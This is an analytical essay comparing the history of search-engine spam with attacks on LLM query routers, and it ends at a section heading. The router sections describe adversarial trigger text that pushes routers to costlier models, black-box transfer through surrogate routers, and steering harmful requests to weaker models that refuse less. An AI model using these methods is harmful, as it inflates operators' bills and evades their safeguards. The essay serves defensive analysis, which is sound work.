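# Does the History of Search-Engine Spam Predict How LLM Routers Will Be Manipulated?

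## Search rankings, query routers and the prediction being tested

A query router is a program that reads a question sent to an AI service and chooses which of several large language models (LLMs) will answer it. Companies use routers mainly to save money, by sending easy questions to a cheap, less capable model (the weak model) and hard ones to an expensive, more capable one (the strong model). Search-engine spam, which is nearly as old as web search, is the practice of altering web pages, or the links between them, so that a search engine ranks a page higher than it deserves.

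In January 2025, *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) reported that a short run of odd text in front of a question could push a router towards the strong model, even if the attacker had never seen the inside of that router. This resembles search spam, in which an outsider also adds text to fool a scoring rule that they cannot inspect. Search companies have dealt with spam for three decades. If the resemblance goes deep, router operators could learn from that history what attacks to expect and how to prepare, but if it is only superficial, relying on that history could lead them to build the wrong defences.

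### Scoring a page

A search engine answers a query by scoring the pages in its index and listing them in order of score. The score combines many ranking signals, which are measurable properties of a page or its links, such as whether the query's words occur in the title or how many other sites link to the page. Operators explain the signals in general terms but keep the exact formula secret, because publishing it would show people how to cheat.

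People click far more on the first few search results than on the rest, and a click can lead to a sale or an advertising fee. A site owner therefore gains from a higher ranking whether or not the page has improved. To rank higher, some owners change the page's own text (content spam), and some arrange for links that point to it (link spam).

### Scoring a query

The router that researchers have studied most chooses between just two models. A scoring function S turns the text of a query, x, into a number, and the router compares that number with a threshold, τ:

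R(x) = strong model if S(x) ≥ τ, and weak model if S(x) < τ.

Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, gave the score a definite meaning: it estimates the probability that the strong model's answer would beat the weak model's. They learned it mostly from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The choice falls before either model has written a word. (Some other systems, called cascades, ask the cheap model first and move up only if its answer looks poor.)

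Ong and colleagues built four versions of S, and most of the published attacks use these four. Similarity-weighted ranking estimates the strong model's chances from the votes on past queries, giving more weight to queries that closely resemble the new one. Matrix factorisation represents each model and each query as a list of numbers, uses these to score how well each model should do on the query, and converts the difference between the scores into a probability. The BERT classifier is a small language model fine-tuned to predict the winner from the query's text. The LLM scorer uses a larger model, Llama 3 8B, for the same task.

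Accounts of the LLM scorer differ. Ong and colleagues describe a model that outputs the win probability directly, while Shafran and colleagues describe one that rates how much an expert would struggle with the query on a scale from 1 to 5. In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe one that predicts the quality of the weak model's answer on a five-point scale, and they use the probability of a rating below 4 as the strong model's win rate. All three versions produce a number to compare with τ, which is what matters to an attacker.

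Ong and colleagues released their code and trained parameters, so their routers became the standard test objects, but they are a narrow sample. *RouteJudge* (2026), a platform for comparing routers, also includes rule-based, graph-based, reward-model and cascade designs. All four RouteLLM designs learned from much the same data, which matters for any claim that an attack on one router carries over to another.

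### Setting the threshold

The scoring function doesn't determine τ, so the operator sets it by calibration. The operator scores a sample of the expected traffic and places τ so that a chosen share of the sample scores at or above it. (Calibration also has a different meaning in statistics, where a calibrated router is one whose predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies.) To send half of the traffic to the strong model, the operator sets τ at the median score. Shafran and colleagues did this separately for four routers and three sets of test questions, which gave them twelve thresholds. Zhang and colleagues also used the median. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, their median was 0.587 for the BERT classifier and 0.245 for matrix factorisation, so the same score of 0.4 would send a query to the weak model under the BERT classifier and to the strong model under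 matrix factorisation.

A threshold also works only for traffic like the sample used to set it. When Shafran and colleagues applied thresholds set on Chatbot Arena conversations to exam questions and school mathematics, about 98% of the queries went to the strong model, even though no attacker was involved. An operator who sees the strong model's share of traffic rise has reason to look for manipulation, but a change in what honest users ask could cause the same rise.

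What does the share do to the bill? Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, write the average cost of a query as

φ · c(strong) + (1 − φ) · c(weak),

where φ is the share of queries that go to the strong model. With a hypothetical price ratio of 25 to 1, and queries of equal length, a router with φ at 5% costs about one eleventh as much as sending everything to the strong model. It follows that an attack which moved every query to the strong model would multiply that operator's bill by eleven. An operator who starts from 50%, the usual setting in the laboratory, would see the bill a little less than double. The laboratory setting therefore makes the possible financial damage look small.

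Some real routers probably send much less than half of their traffic to their top models. In mid-2026 the automatic router of OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, chose OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for only about 10% of requests and Google's cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite for about a third, according to 潘 in *当AI账单失控，模型路由器成为企业降本新宠*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The router could also choose other capable models, so the 10% figure is only a hint about φ.

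### Which products route queries

Query routers are easy to confuse with two other mechanisms, mixtures of experts and proxies. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only some parts of the network. As Elbakoury and colleagues point out, this selection is learned in training and happens inside one model, hidden from the application calling it. A proxy or gateway passes API calls (requests from one program to another) to whichever model the caller has named, though it may still choose a host. OpenRouter, for example, separates model routing, which determines which model answers, from provider routing, which determines whose servers run it. An attacker can manipulate a router by adding words to a query because the router's choice of model depends on the words, unlike a plain proxy's. Routers and proxies often come in one package,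 as with LiteLLM's *Auto Router [Add-on]*, which adds routing to a gateway.

At the end of 2026, routers are ordinary commercial products, and several are more complicated than the formula above. The current version of OpenRouter's *Auto Router* uses a fast "decision model" to rate eleven aspects of each request, including its difficulty and whether a bigger model would help. A policy then weighs these ratings against live prices and benchmark results. Earlier in the year, the *Auto Router* ran on technology from another company, NotDiamond, so anyone who had studied the old router would have had to study the new one from scratch.

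Microsoft's router predicts how well each available model would do on a prompt. In its default mode, it picks the cheapest model within roughly 1% to 2% of the best prediction, and in its cost-saving mode, within 5% or 6%. Amazon's AWS also lets customers set a required difference in predicted quality, with a fallback model if no candidate meets it. To manipulate rules like these, an attacker has to widen the predicted gap between the models. Making a query look difficult may not be enough if that lowers every model's prediction together. The attacker may also control only part of the input, since Microsoft's router bases its prediction on the developer's instructions, the tool definitions and the earlier conversation as well as the user's latest message.

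Newer entrants include Cloudflare, whose router went into public beta in October. It scores requests for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026). Some coding tools also use routers. Replit's *Use Auto Mode* describes a setting that selects a model for each task, and GitHub's *Auto model selection now routes based on your task in VS Code* (2026) announced the same for its Copilot assistant. GitHub excludes the most expensive models from the pool, which limits what anyone can gain by manipulating the router.

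OpenAI has mostly removed the best-known router, which would have been the most tempting one for ordinary users to manipulate. GPT-5 brought routing to public attention by switching between models inside ChatGPT, and many users found the switching opaque. By March 2026, The Decoder reported, automatic switching had become an option in a settings menu. Paying users now mostly choose for themselves how much the model thinks, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains, although ChatGPT Business keeps an automatic setting. In company and university accounts, the fast mode "no longer automatically switches to a higher thinking level" unless the account has special medical routing, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*. OpenAI has also advised that even asking ChatGPT to "think harder" does not trigger a switch on the Plus and Pro plans.

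Shafran and colleagues describe two motives for fooling a router. A hostile person may want to run up a company's bill, or a customer may want a stronger model at a lower price. If an application charges X per query and the strong model costs Y when bought directly, with Y greater than X, the customer gains Y − X on every upgraded query. Both motives depend on someone else paying for the model. OpenRouter and GitHub charge the caller according to the model selected, so a caller who fools the router just pays more. The risk falls on businesses that put a router behind a flat price or a free service. Zhang and colleagues add a third motive, which is to steer a harmful request to a weaker model that is less likely to refuse it.

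### Attacking a rule one cannot see

Trigger text, also called a gadget, a trigger or an adversarial suffix, is the words or tokens that an attacker adds to a query to change the router's choice. An attacker who knows the scoring function can find such text by trial and error, swapping tokens and keeping the changes that raise the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the target's code, parameters or internal scores, so they usually prepare the trigger text on a surrogate, a stand-in router that they own, and then use it on the target. If it works there, the attack transfers.

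Shafran and colleagues assume in this setting that the surrogate learned from data similar to the target's, and that the attacker sends no practice queries to the target. The first assumption favors the attacker, since a company's training data is usually private, but the second is a severe restriction. OpenRouter and Microsoft both name the chosen model in every response, and OpenRouter will also give the reason for the choice on request. A developer who calls these services can therefore watch the router's decisions one by one, much as a site owner can look up a page's rank. Someone who only uses an application built on them may never see that information.

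Reports of success use two measures that are easy to mix up. The strong-model share is the share of all queries that go to the strong model, including those that would have gone there anyway. The upgrade rate counts only the queries that normally go to the weak model, and gives the share of them that the trigger text moves. If s is the strong-model share before the attack and u the upgrade rate, and no query moves down, the share afterwards is

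s + (1 − s) · u.

In one test with full access to the LLM scorer, Shafran and colleagues raised the share of queries sent to the strong model from 57% to 88%, which they describe as 88% rerouting success. The upgrade rate was 73%. Trigger text that had no effect would have scored 57% on the first measure and zero on the second. The upgrade rate is therefore a better measure of what an attack achieves, though the strong-model share is more useful for estimating its cost.

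### Four claims in one prediction

The prediction that LLM routers will be manipulated as search engines were is too vague to test as it stands, because it combines four claims, some of which could be true and others false.

One part of the prediction is that outsiders infer hidden rules. For search, the evidence comes from the historical record and from studies that try to recover ranking signals from published results. Theory can also show how much an outsider could learn from a given number of attempts. For routers, the evidence comes from transfer experiments and tests of commercial services. The commercial tests deserve more weight because when an attack transfers between two RouteLLM designs, that may be due in large part to their shared training data.

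Another claim is that manipulation adapts to each defence. Search history supports this if spammers changed their methods after a search engine changed its rules, and the new methods worked. The equivalent for routers is an adaptive attack, which the attacker redesigns with knowledge of the defence. A filter that stops every known trigger text has passed an easier test, because nobody has yet tried to get around it.

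Laboratory success rates cannot settle whether manipulation becomes common in practice, because that depends on how people behave. Testing this claim requires data on how much of the web was spam, how many real queries contain trigger text, and what incidents operators have reported. A lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that nothing is happening, since operators have little reason to publish their logs. Incentives also matter, because even a trick that works every time will stay rare if hardly anyone profits from it.

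Operators most need to know whether the last claim is true, that the defences which worked for search will work for routers. Testing it requires evidence that a given defence reduced search spam, followed by a test of its counterpart on routers that measures both the share of attacks caught and the false-positive rate (the share of honest queries wrongly flagged). Some defences may have no counterpart, such as judging a page by the sites that link to it, because queries have no incoming links.

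## What spammers did and how search engines responded

Spammers targeted the first web search engines in the 1990s. In 2005, two Stanford computer scientists, Zoltán Gyöngyi and Hector Garcia-Molina, catalogued spammers' techniques in a paper called *Web Spam Taxonomy*. *Web Spam Taxonomy* separates boosting, which raises a page's score, from hiding, which conceals the boosting. Boosting is either content spam or link spam. Hiding includes invisible text, redirection (sending visitors to another page as soon as the first one loads) and cloaking, in which a site shows one page to people and a different one to the search engine's crawler, the program that collects pages for the index.

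Search engines have changed what the score measures, filtered out pages and links that look manipulated, penalised whole sites, and written rules for people to enforce. They adopted these four responses in roughly that order and still use all of them. Spammers reacted to each one, which fits the prediction about routers. But some responses made cheating harder, while others mostly moved it elsewhere.

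### New signals

Early search engines judged a page largely by its words. A common formula was TF-IDF:

score(p, q) = the sum of TF(t) · IDF(t) over every word t that occurs in both page p and query q.

TF, the term frequency, is the share of the page's words that are t. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is larger for words that few pages contain. Farooq (2019) points out in *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* that a spammer has full control of TF but can't change IDF, which depends on everybody else's pages. Spammers therefore used keyword stuffing, which means repeating a word to raise its TF. If "camera" accounts for 3 words of a 300-word page, adding it another 27 times raises its contribution to the score about ninefold. A spammer could also add thousands of unrelated words to a page so that it matched many queries. This worked best for rare words.

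Pages stuffed with keywords looked ridiculous, so spammers hid the extra words by printing them in the background colour. They also filled the keywords meta tag, a field in the page's code that browsers don't display. Most search engines responded by ignoring the meta tag. They could hardly ignore the words in the body of the page, so they needed a signal that the page's owner did not write.

Links from other people's sites looked like one. Sergey Brin and Larry Page, the founders of Google, published PageRank in 1998. It treats a link as a vote, and a vote from an important page counts for more:

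r(p) = c · Σ r(q)/|q| + (1 − c)/N.

The sum runs over all pages q that link to p, |q| is the number of links on q, N is the number of pages on the web, and c, the damping factor, is usually 0.85. The rank r(p) is the share of time a person would spend on p if they clicked a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumped to a random page. If every page has at least one link, the ranks add up to 1, so the average is 1/N.

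The weak spot is the last term. Every page receives (1 − c)/N for free, including a page that someone made this morning and nobody has ever visited. To collect these free shares, a spammer builds a link farm, a set of fake pages whose only job is to link to a target. Suppose there are k fake pages, each linking only to the target, and the target links back to all of them. If the target's rank is t and each fake page's rank is f, then

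f = c · t/k + (1 − c)/N,

t = c · k · f + (1 − c)/N.

Putting the first equation into the second gives t = c²t + (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N, and therefore

t = (ck + 1)/((1 + c)N).

With c = 0.85 and k = 1,000, the target scores 851/(1.85N), or about 460/N. This is about 460 times the average, even though no real site links to the target.

The farm redistributes rank among its own pages. Its 1,001 pages together hold 1,001/N, exactly their fair share of the web's total, but the links concentrate nearly half of that on the target and leave each fake page with about 0.54/N. The target's links back to the fake pages also raise its score by keeping rank circulating inside the farm. If the target linked only to outside pages, it would score about 128/N. Because the gain grows in proportion to k, the cost of rank depends on the cost of making fake pages, which is very low once a program can write them.

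It follows that the gain disappears if the free share goes only to pages that somebody has checked. This was the idea of Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, which appeared in 2004. An expert vets a small seed set of pages, S, and trust flows outward from them along links:

r(p) = c · Σ r(q)/|q| + (1 − c) · d(p),

where d(p) is 1/|S| for a page in the seed set and zero for any other. For the link farm the equations shrink to f = c · t/k and t = c · k · f, so t = c²t, and the only solution is t = 0. A million fake pages would do no better than a thousand.

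TrustRank still requires someone to choose the seed pages. *A Survey on Web Spam Detection Methods* (Ghiam and Nemaney Pour, 2012) describes two options that Gyöngyi and colleagues considered: pages with many outgoing links, which lead to more of the web, and pages with a high PageRank, which are more reliable but identify fewer good pages. According to Search Engine Watch's *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, the method could filter spam out of "a significant fraction of the web" using a seed set of fewer than 200 sites. The test used the search engine AltaVista's index of the web. How far any company's live ranking ever relied on TrustRank is not public.

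TrustRank assumes that good sites rarely link to bad ones. When a good site does link to the target page, the farm can again raise the target's score. If the target receives trust x from outside the farm, its total trust is t = x + c²t, so t = x/(1 − c²), or about 3.6x. This multiplier is the same however many fake pages the farm has. In an imaginary web of a million pages with 200 seeds, a spammer who obtains one of the 50 links on a seed page receives at least 12.75 millionths of the total trust, which the farm raises to about 46 millionths. An average page under PageRank has one millionth, and the spammer would have needed a farm of about 100 pages to reach 46 millionths under that system.

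Such links were easy to get. Ghiam and Nemaney Pour report that Chen and colleagues found many spam pages with plenty of incoming links from good pages. Farooq lists ways to get them, such as posting in blog comments, slipping an entry into a web directory, or building a "honey pot", a set of useful pages that attracts honest links and contains hidden links to the spam. Chen and colleagues tried to repair TrustRank by removing pages whose incoming links grew unusually fast, but this misses spam pages whose links seldom change. TrustRank also puts honest people at a disadvantage, since a good new page scores zero until a chain of links connects it to a seed. A follow-up paper, *Topical TrustRank* (2006), said that no universal method could detect all kinds of spam at once.

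In January 2005 Google, Yahoo and Microsoft's MSN agreed not to count a link as a vote if its code carried the label "nofollow". Blog software could then add the label to every link in readers' comments, so that comment spam would not improve a site's ranking. Spammers kept posting because it took almost no effort and not every blog used the label.

Some site owners found another use for nofollow. A page divides its rank among its links, so they labelled the links to their own unimportant pages to send more rank to the important ones. In 2009 Matt Cutts, who ran Google's web-spam team, disclosed that Google had stopped this by counting the labelled links in the division and discarding their share of the rank.

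Together, trusted seeds and nofollow raised the value of ordinary links on respectable sites, which search engines still counted. People who could not get these links by trickery could buy them.

### Filters

A new signal changes the score of every page, while a filter removes or discounts only what it flags as manipulation. The filter's designers therefore have to worry about honest pages that look like spam.

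The obvious test for cloaking is to fetch a page once as a crawler and once as an ordinary browser, then compare the copies. Ghiam and Nemaney Pour describe an early version by Najork that flagged any page whose copies differed, including honest pages that had changed between the two visits. Wu and Davison added a second crawler copy. If the browser's copy differs from the crawler's by more than the two crawler copies differ from each other, the page is probably cloaking. They still had to choose a threshold, and a higher one made the flags more reliable but missed more cloaking.

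Wu and Davison also wrote a filter for link farms. In a farm, a page links back to many of the pages that link to it. Their program marked a page as suspect if it exchanged links with at least three neighbours, then added any page that linked to three or more suspects. It would catch the farm in the calculation above. The spammer could escape by removing the target's links back to the other pages, but the target's score would then fall from 460/N to 128/N, so a filter can reduce the gain from spam even when the spammer evades it. The filter was precise but missed some spam. A successor that looked across several domains found more, at the risk of flagging legitimate pages.

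Spammers filled pages with text copied from other sites, and search engines began to penalise duplicates. According to Farooq, spammers responded by "article spinning", or rewording the stolen text so that it no longer matched the original.

Reworded text is hard to catch with a fixed rule, and so are worthless articles written from scratch. By 2010, companies known as content farms were publishing enormous numbers of these articles on whatever people searched for. Google responded in February 2011 by releasing Panda, which noticeably affected about 12% of American queries. That March, Cutts and his colleague Amit Singhal told *Wired* that they had asked people to rate sites on questions such as whether they would trust the site with their credit card, then looked for a classifier that would reproduce the ratings. Panda judged sites as well as pages, so a site's weak articles could lower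 the rankings of its good ones. In response, HubPages, which published the work of thousands of writers, moved each writer to a separate subdomain. It told *The Wall Street Journal* that summer that some of the lost traffic had returned.

Google now uses SpamBrain, a machine-learning system dating from 2018, for much of this work. In December 2022 it used SpamBrain to identify both sites that buy links and sites that exist to sell them, and cancelled the value of the links. Google calls any notable improvement in its automatic detection a "spam update", and warns that after a site stops breaking its spam rules, its systems may take months to recognise the change.

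These updates vary greatly in length. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) lists one in June 2021 that took a day and another, aimed at links, that took 29 days that summer. Google's *August 2025 spam update* (2025) ran for almost four weeks. In 2026 Google released four updates, in March, June, August and September. Google's *August 2026 spam update* (2026) began on 18 August and finished within three days. The next began on 24 September, only 37 days after the August update started, and took two weeks (Schwartz, *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out*, 2026).

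Google does not explain what these updates target. PPC Land (2026) noted in August that Google had used the phrase "a normal spam update" for the third time that year and had given no list of targets. Someone whose page falls in the rankings therefore has to guess which practice caused the drop. This hinders spammers, but also honest site owners, who may try to fix something that was never the problem.

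### Penalties on whole sites

When a search engine discounts a bad link, the spammer loses only what they paid for it. A penalty also takes away rank that the site earned honestly, which matters most to companies with a lot to lose.

The best-documented case is that of the American department store J.C. Penney, which around the end of 2010 ranked remarkably high in Google's unpaid results for practically everything it sold. *The New York Times* asked a specialist in search engine optimisation (SEO, the practice of raising sites' search rankings) to find out why. Search Engine Land's *New York Times Exposes J.C. Penney Link Scheme* reports that thousands of seemingly unrelated sites were linking to Penney's site, and that many of them appeared to contain nothing but links. Most of the links had descriptive anchor text, the words a visitor clicks on. Search engines give these words a lot of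 weight because they usually describe the linked page, so the planted links made Penney's pages look more relevant to particular products as well as more popular.

The newspaper took its findings to Google, and Penney's rankings fell within hours. According to AdPulp, Penney ranked first for "Samsonite carry on luggage" at 7 p.m. on the Wednesday before the article appeared, and 71st two hours later. Over the same two hours, it fell from first to 68th for "living room furniture". Penney denied doing anything wrong and fired its search consultants, SearchDex. The Drum's *New York Times exposes JC Penney’s Google search secrets* (2011) cites a study by the advertising network Chitika in which 34% of Google's traffic went to the first result, about twice as much as to the second.

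Enforcement took about two hours once someone at Google decided to act. Detection was slower, and in this case it came from a newspaper. Google had by then used PageRank for more than a decade and had a dedicated spam team for years, but it was still counting thousands of links from sites unrelated to furniture or luggage. Other buyers of links presumably never attracted a reporter's attention.

In April 2012 Google automated this kind of penalty with Penguin, which demoted sites for link schemes and keyword stuffing and affected about 3% of English-language queries. Link builders then looked for links that seemed more natural. Google's current rules show what they tried. The list of forbidden links now includes links in guest articles, press releases, widgets, site template footers, forum signatures, and reviews written in exchange for free products.

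Penguin also made it possible to harm a competitor by buying bad links to its site. The links to a site are on other people's pages, so it is hard to prove who put them there, a problem that had already come up with Penney's denial. In October 2012 Google gave site owners a tool for disavowing links they did not want counted. In 2016 it changed Penguin to mostly ignore bad links instead of demoting the whole site. This removed the new way of harming competitors, but it also made buying links less risky, since a buyer whom Penguin caught would now lose little more than the price of the links. Google could still demote a whole site after a person had reviewed the case.

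### Rules that people enforce

Google's recent rules depend on why somebody published a page, which software has much more trouble determining than whether text is white on a white background. A violation can lead to a "manual action", in which a human reviewer demotes or removes pages. The site's owner gets a notice and can ask for reconsideration.

Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced three such rules. One concerns expired domains. When the owner of a web address lets it lapse, the links to it remain, and a spammer who buys the address inherits them. Search Engine Journal gives the example of The Hairpin, a popular site run by women that stopped publishing in 2018. Its domain expired in 2023, and a Serbian DJ bought it, filled it with AI-generated articles, and changed the bylines on some of the old articles to the names of men who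 had no online presence. He admitted to *Wired* that he had bought the domain for its reputation. By March 2024 Google had removed the site from its index. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina had listed this trick in 2005, but AI had since made it much cheaper to fill an abandoned site with text.

The rule on scaled content replaced an older one against "automatically-generated content". Google explained that it could no longer always tell whether a program had produced a low-quality page. The new rule therefore covers pages produced in large numbers mainly to manipulate rankings, whether a person, a machine or both wrote them. Google gave up trying to identify the method and made purpose the test. But it has to infer purpose, and an honest publisher may also use AI to produce many pages.

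The third rule deals with what Google called site reputation abuse. A company that sells, say, casino advertising pays a trusted newspaper or medical site to host its pages, which then rank on the strength of the host's reputation. This practice succeeded paid links, in which spammers paid respectable sites to link to their pages. The rule took effect in May 2024 and at first exempted pages that the host closely supervised. Hosts and their partners could point to some form of supervision, and that November Google announced in *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) that no amount of supervision would exempt a page. On the same page, Google warned that moving the offending pages to another well-known site might repeat the violation there, but said that moving them to a new domain with no reputation was unlikely to be a problem. Google's general rules now also treat creating new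 subdomains or sites to continue a violation as "circumvention", for which it can remove more of a site from its results.

This time publishers and regulators resisted. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an inquiry under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on very large online platforms. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU to probe Google policy on news outlets* (2025) reported that the Commission wanted to know whether Google was demoting news sites for carrying material from commercial partners. Google gave way in part in its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). Since 30 August 2026, manual actions under this rule have had no effect on what people in the European Economic Area see, though they still apply everywhere else. In Europe, Google may instead treat the rented section as separate from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. Google's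 reviewers are also again considering how much editorial control the host has, a test Google abandoned in 2024.

A Commission spokesman said the old policy had "unfairly penalised publishers", according to Citizen Digital's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine*. *Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, disagrees, counting the change as a cost of the law. Google warned that an overbroad reading of the law could stop it from dealing with real threats. The two regions now have different rules for the same pages, so comparing how much spam each lets through would provide better evidence than any of these statements.

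Human enforcement also depends on someone noticing a violation. On 14 April 2026, Google's *Latest documentation updates* announced that reports from the public could now lead to manual actions. This had already happened to J.C. Penney, but making it official policy gives companies an incentive to report their rivals. Nine days later, after feedback, Google clarified when and why it would act on a report.

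Another change that month shows a drawback of written rules: Google has to warn people before it enforces them. Google's *Introducing a new spam policy for "back button hijacking"* (2026) banned code that stops visitors from returning to the previous page, and gave site owners until 15 June to remove it. The notice was fair to those who had unknowingly picked up the code from an advertising supplier, a possibility Google mentions, but it also let those using the code knowingly continue for two more months.

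### Manipulating AI answers

Google now puts AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its ordinary results, and offers a conversational search called AI Mode. Both draw on web pages, so a company can try to influence their answers. For a while, a company could publish an article ranking itself "the best" in its field, even on its own website, and AI Overviews would repeat the claim, according to PPC Land. The search consultant Lily Ray called the method "remarkably simple".

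On 15 May 2026 Google extended its definition of spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". It described this as a clarification, and it published a guide to legitimate ways of appearing in AI answers on the same day. The methods it was banning were mostly familiar ones, such as mass-produced pages and biased reviews, with a new place to appear. That suggests that people who want to manipulate an AI system will try their existing tools first, at least while these still work. (Researchers have also attacked the neural networks inside ranking systems more directly, with text that they optimised for the purpose.)

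Some evidence suggests that the self-ranking lists have become less useful. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports Ray's test of 100 queries about business software. Of the AI answers that cited a list in which a company ranked itself first, 83% did not recommend that company. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the answers would have recommended the same companies if they had published nothing. Rijo points out that Ray has a commercial interest, since consultancies like hers sell help to sites that Google has penalised. Still, a company that counted only citations would have overestimated what its list achieved, because most of the citations came without a recommendation.

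On 1 October that year, Google added to its guidance that publishers must check AI-generated material by hand before publishing it. *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that later that month Google extended its advice on user-generated spam to tools that let people publish generated pages and web apps. Spammers can use such tools to put pages on someone else's domain without paying for the space.

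In *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*, Schwartz (2026) describes an interview in which Mueller, who speaks for Google's search team, advised against the lists because Google's systems would eventually catch up. Google has every reason to encourage that belief, and catching up can take a long time. Google introduced a rule against expired-domain spam nineteen years after the taxonomy described it, although its filters may well have caught some of it in the meantime.

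## Studies of how ranking signals were inferred and how much spam got through

Keeping the ranking formula secret protects a search engine only if outsiders can't work out the signals. Some researchers have tried to infer them by collecting Google's results and looking for features that highly ranked pages share. Internal information about Google's ranking became public in 2023 and 2024, so we can now check some of what outsiders believed.

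### Reconstructing a ranking from its results

Bifet, Castillo and colleagues (2005), in *An Analysis of Factors Used in Search Engine Ranking*, sent Google 48 queries in four groups: artists' names, American states, long strings of statistical terms, and phrases that attract spam, such as "cheap software" and "free ringtones". They downloaded up to 100 results for each query and measured features that anyone could see, including how often the query's words occurred on the page, how many pages linked to it, and the rough PageRank shown in Google's browser toolbar.

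They did not try to predict a page's exact position. They took two pages from the same results, with feature lists u and v, and trained a program to predict which one Google ranked higher. If Google's score were a weighted sum of these features, with weights w, the second page would outrank the first exactly when

w · (v − u) > 0,

so learning to order pairs would amount to learning the weights. In each group the program learned from seven queries, two more served to adjust the model, and the last three were the test. Without separate test queries, as Bifet and colleagues point out, they could have reported almost any accuracy they liked, because they had so many features and models to choose from.

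On the test queries, the best models ordered between 62.5% (the spam phrases) and 67.5% (the statistical terms) of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. This was hardly better than sorting pages by the single most useful feature, and for the states the best model used only the number of incoming links. For artists' names, the best model did slightly worse than chance at telling the first result from those below it.

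Bifet and colleagues doubted that more data would help much. They thought the important features were ones they could not observe, and suggested search logs, the age of links, and how often a page changed. Even the features they could observe were partly inaccurate, since Google published only approximate PageRanks and a lower bound on the number of links. They also suspected that Google treated different kinds of query differently. The ranking for "adversarial" changed when the query also excluded that word spelled backwards, although the exclusion should have made no difference. This is one observation about one query, but the added exclusion resembles a harmless form of trigger text.

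Rankings were hardest to predict for the spam phrases, the queries on which outsiders had the most to gain. Incoming links were again the best single feature, but they ordered only 57% of the pairs correctly. Bifet and colleagues suggest that Google could not safely rely on any one signal for such queries. It is also possible that everyone competing for "cheap software" already had plenty of links, so links no longer distinguished higher-ranked pages from lower-ranked ones.

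Su, Hu and colleagues (2010), in *How to Improve Your Google Ranking*, were far more successful. In May 2009 they collected the first 100 results for each of 60 keywords (Linux commands, chemical elements, and terms from music and astronomy) and measured 17 features of each page. They trained a model on 15 keywords and tested it on the other 45. For 78% of the test keywords, it picked at least seven of Google's top ten pages. Ten pages chosen at random would include one of them on average.

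Their model also used a weighted sum, but applied it in three rounds. The first round sorted the 100 pages and kept the best 50, the second used new weights to reduce these to 25, and the third used another set to choose the final ten. The model found at least eight of Google's top ten for 18% of the keywords with a single set of weights, and for 54% with the three rounds. This suggests that Google's formula was not a simple weighted sum, at least of these 17 features.

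The two studies' results conflict less than they appear to. Su and colleagues ignored the order within the top ten and only separated those pages from the other ninety, which is easier than ordering neighbouring pages. Bifet and colleagues' accuracy also rose when the two pages being compared were far apart in the results, from 64.6% to 73.2% for the states. The keywords differed too. Few people make money by ranking first for "pizzicato" or "tcpdump", so the 78% is weak evidence about contested searches.

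Another experiment by Su and colleagues fits the suspicion about hidden features. For 60 popular keywords, they looked only at pages less than a day old, which had not yet received a PageRank. Their model now found at least eight of the top ten for 92% of the keywords. They attributed the improvement to having fewer and more closely related features. But a day-old page also has almost no history of links or visits, so Google has much less information about it that outsiders lack.

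### Features that predict rank without affecting it

PageRank had the largest weight in the model that Su and colleagues fitted, followed in order by the keyword's presence in the site's name, the page's title, and the description meta tag, a short summary in the page's code. That September, Google (2009) stated that it used neither the description tag nor the keywords tag in ranking. Consistent with this, the model gave the keywords tag little weight, but it ranked the description tag fourth of 17 features.

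Google's statement is only its own word, and Google has misled people about other signals. Still, the statement and the model could both be right, because a person who takes the trouble to write a description probably takes trouble over the rest of the page. Suppose that Google's score is s = a · h, where h is some quality that outsiders can't measure, and that they can measure x = h + e, where e is unrelated noise. The line that best predicts s from x has the slope

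a · Var(h) / (Var(h) + Var(e)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much a quantity varies between pages. If h and e vary equally, the slope is a/2, and the outsider seems to have discovered a signal with half the weight of the real one. Yet a spammer who raises x without changing h gains nothing. The model predicts the ranks of pages as people have already written them, and fails once somebody uses it as a recipe.

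The description tag might also affect rank indirectly, even if the ranking formula never reads it. Google said that it sometimes shows the description under a page's title in the results. A more attractive description may bring more clicks, and Google has long used clicks in ranking.

Conversely, a signal that Google does use can look unimportant. If every competing page has the keyword in its title, the title cannot explain why some rank higher than others. Both studies also looked only at pages that had already reached the results. A page with few links must have had something else in its favour to get there, such as very relevant text. Among the listed pages, strong links will therefore tend to go with weaker text, and each signal will seem to matter less than it does.

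Su and colleagues claimed to have confirmed a rumour that Google was biased against blogs, but the claim is hard to accept. They labelled a page as a blog if the word "blog" appeared in its address, title or search snippet, and their model's predictions improved when this label counted against the page. Google ranked one post about a Linux firewall 62nd, while the model would have put it 22nd without the penalty. Anything else that blogs have in common, such as readers losing interest in old posts, could produce the same pattern.

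Testing whether a ranking signal matters requires changing it while keeping everything else the same. Pringle, Allison and Dowe built artificial websites for a 1998 study, which Bifet and colleagues describe. Unlike later researchers, they could see each result's actual score, because the search engine Infoseek showed it to users. Google shows only the order of results, so researchers can't see a small rise in a page's score until the page overtakes another.

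### Rank changes designed to confuse testers

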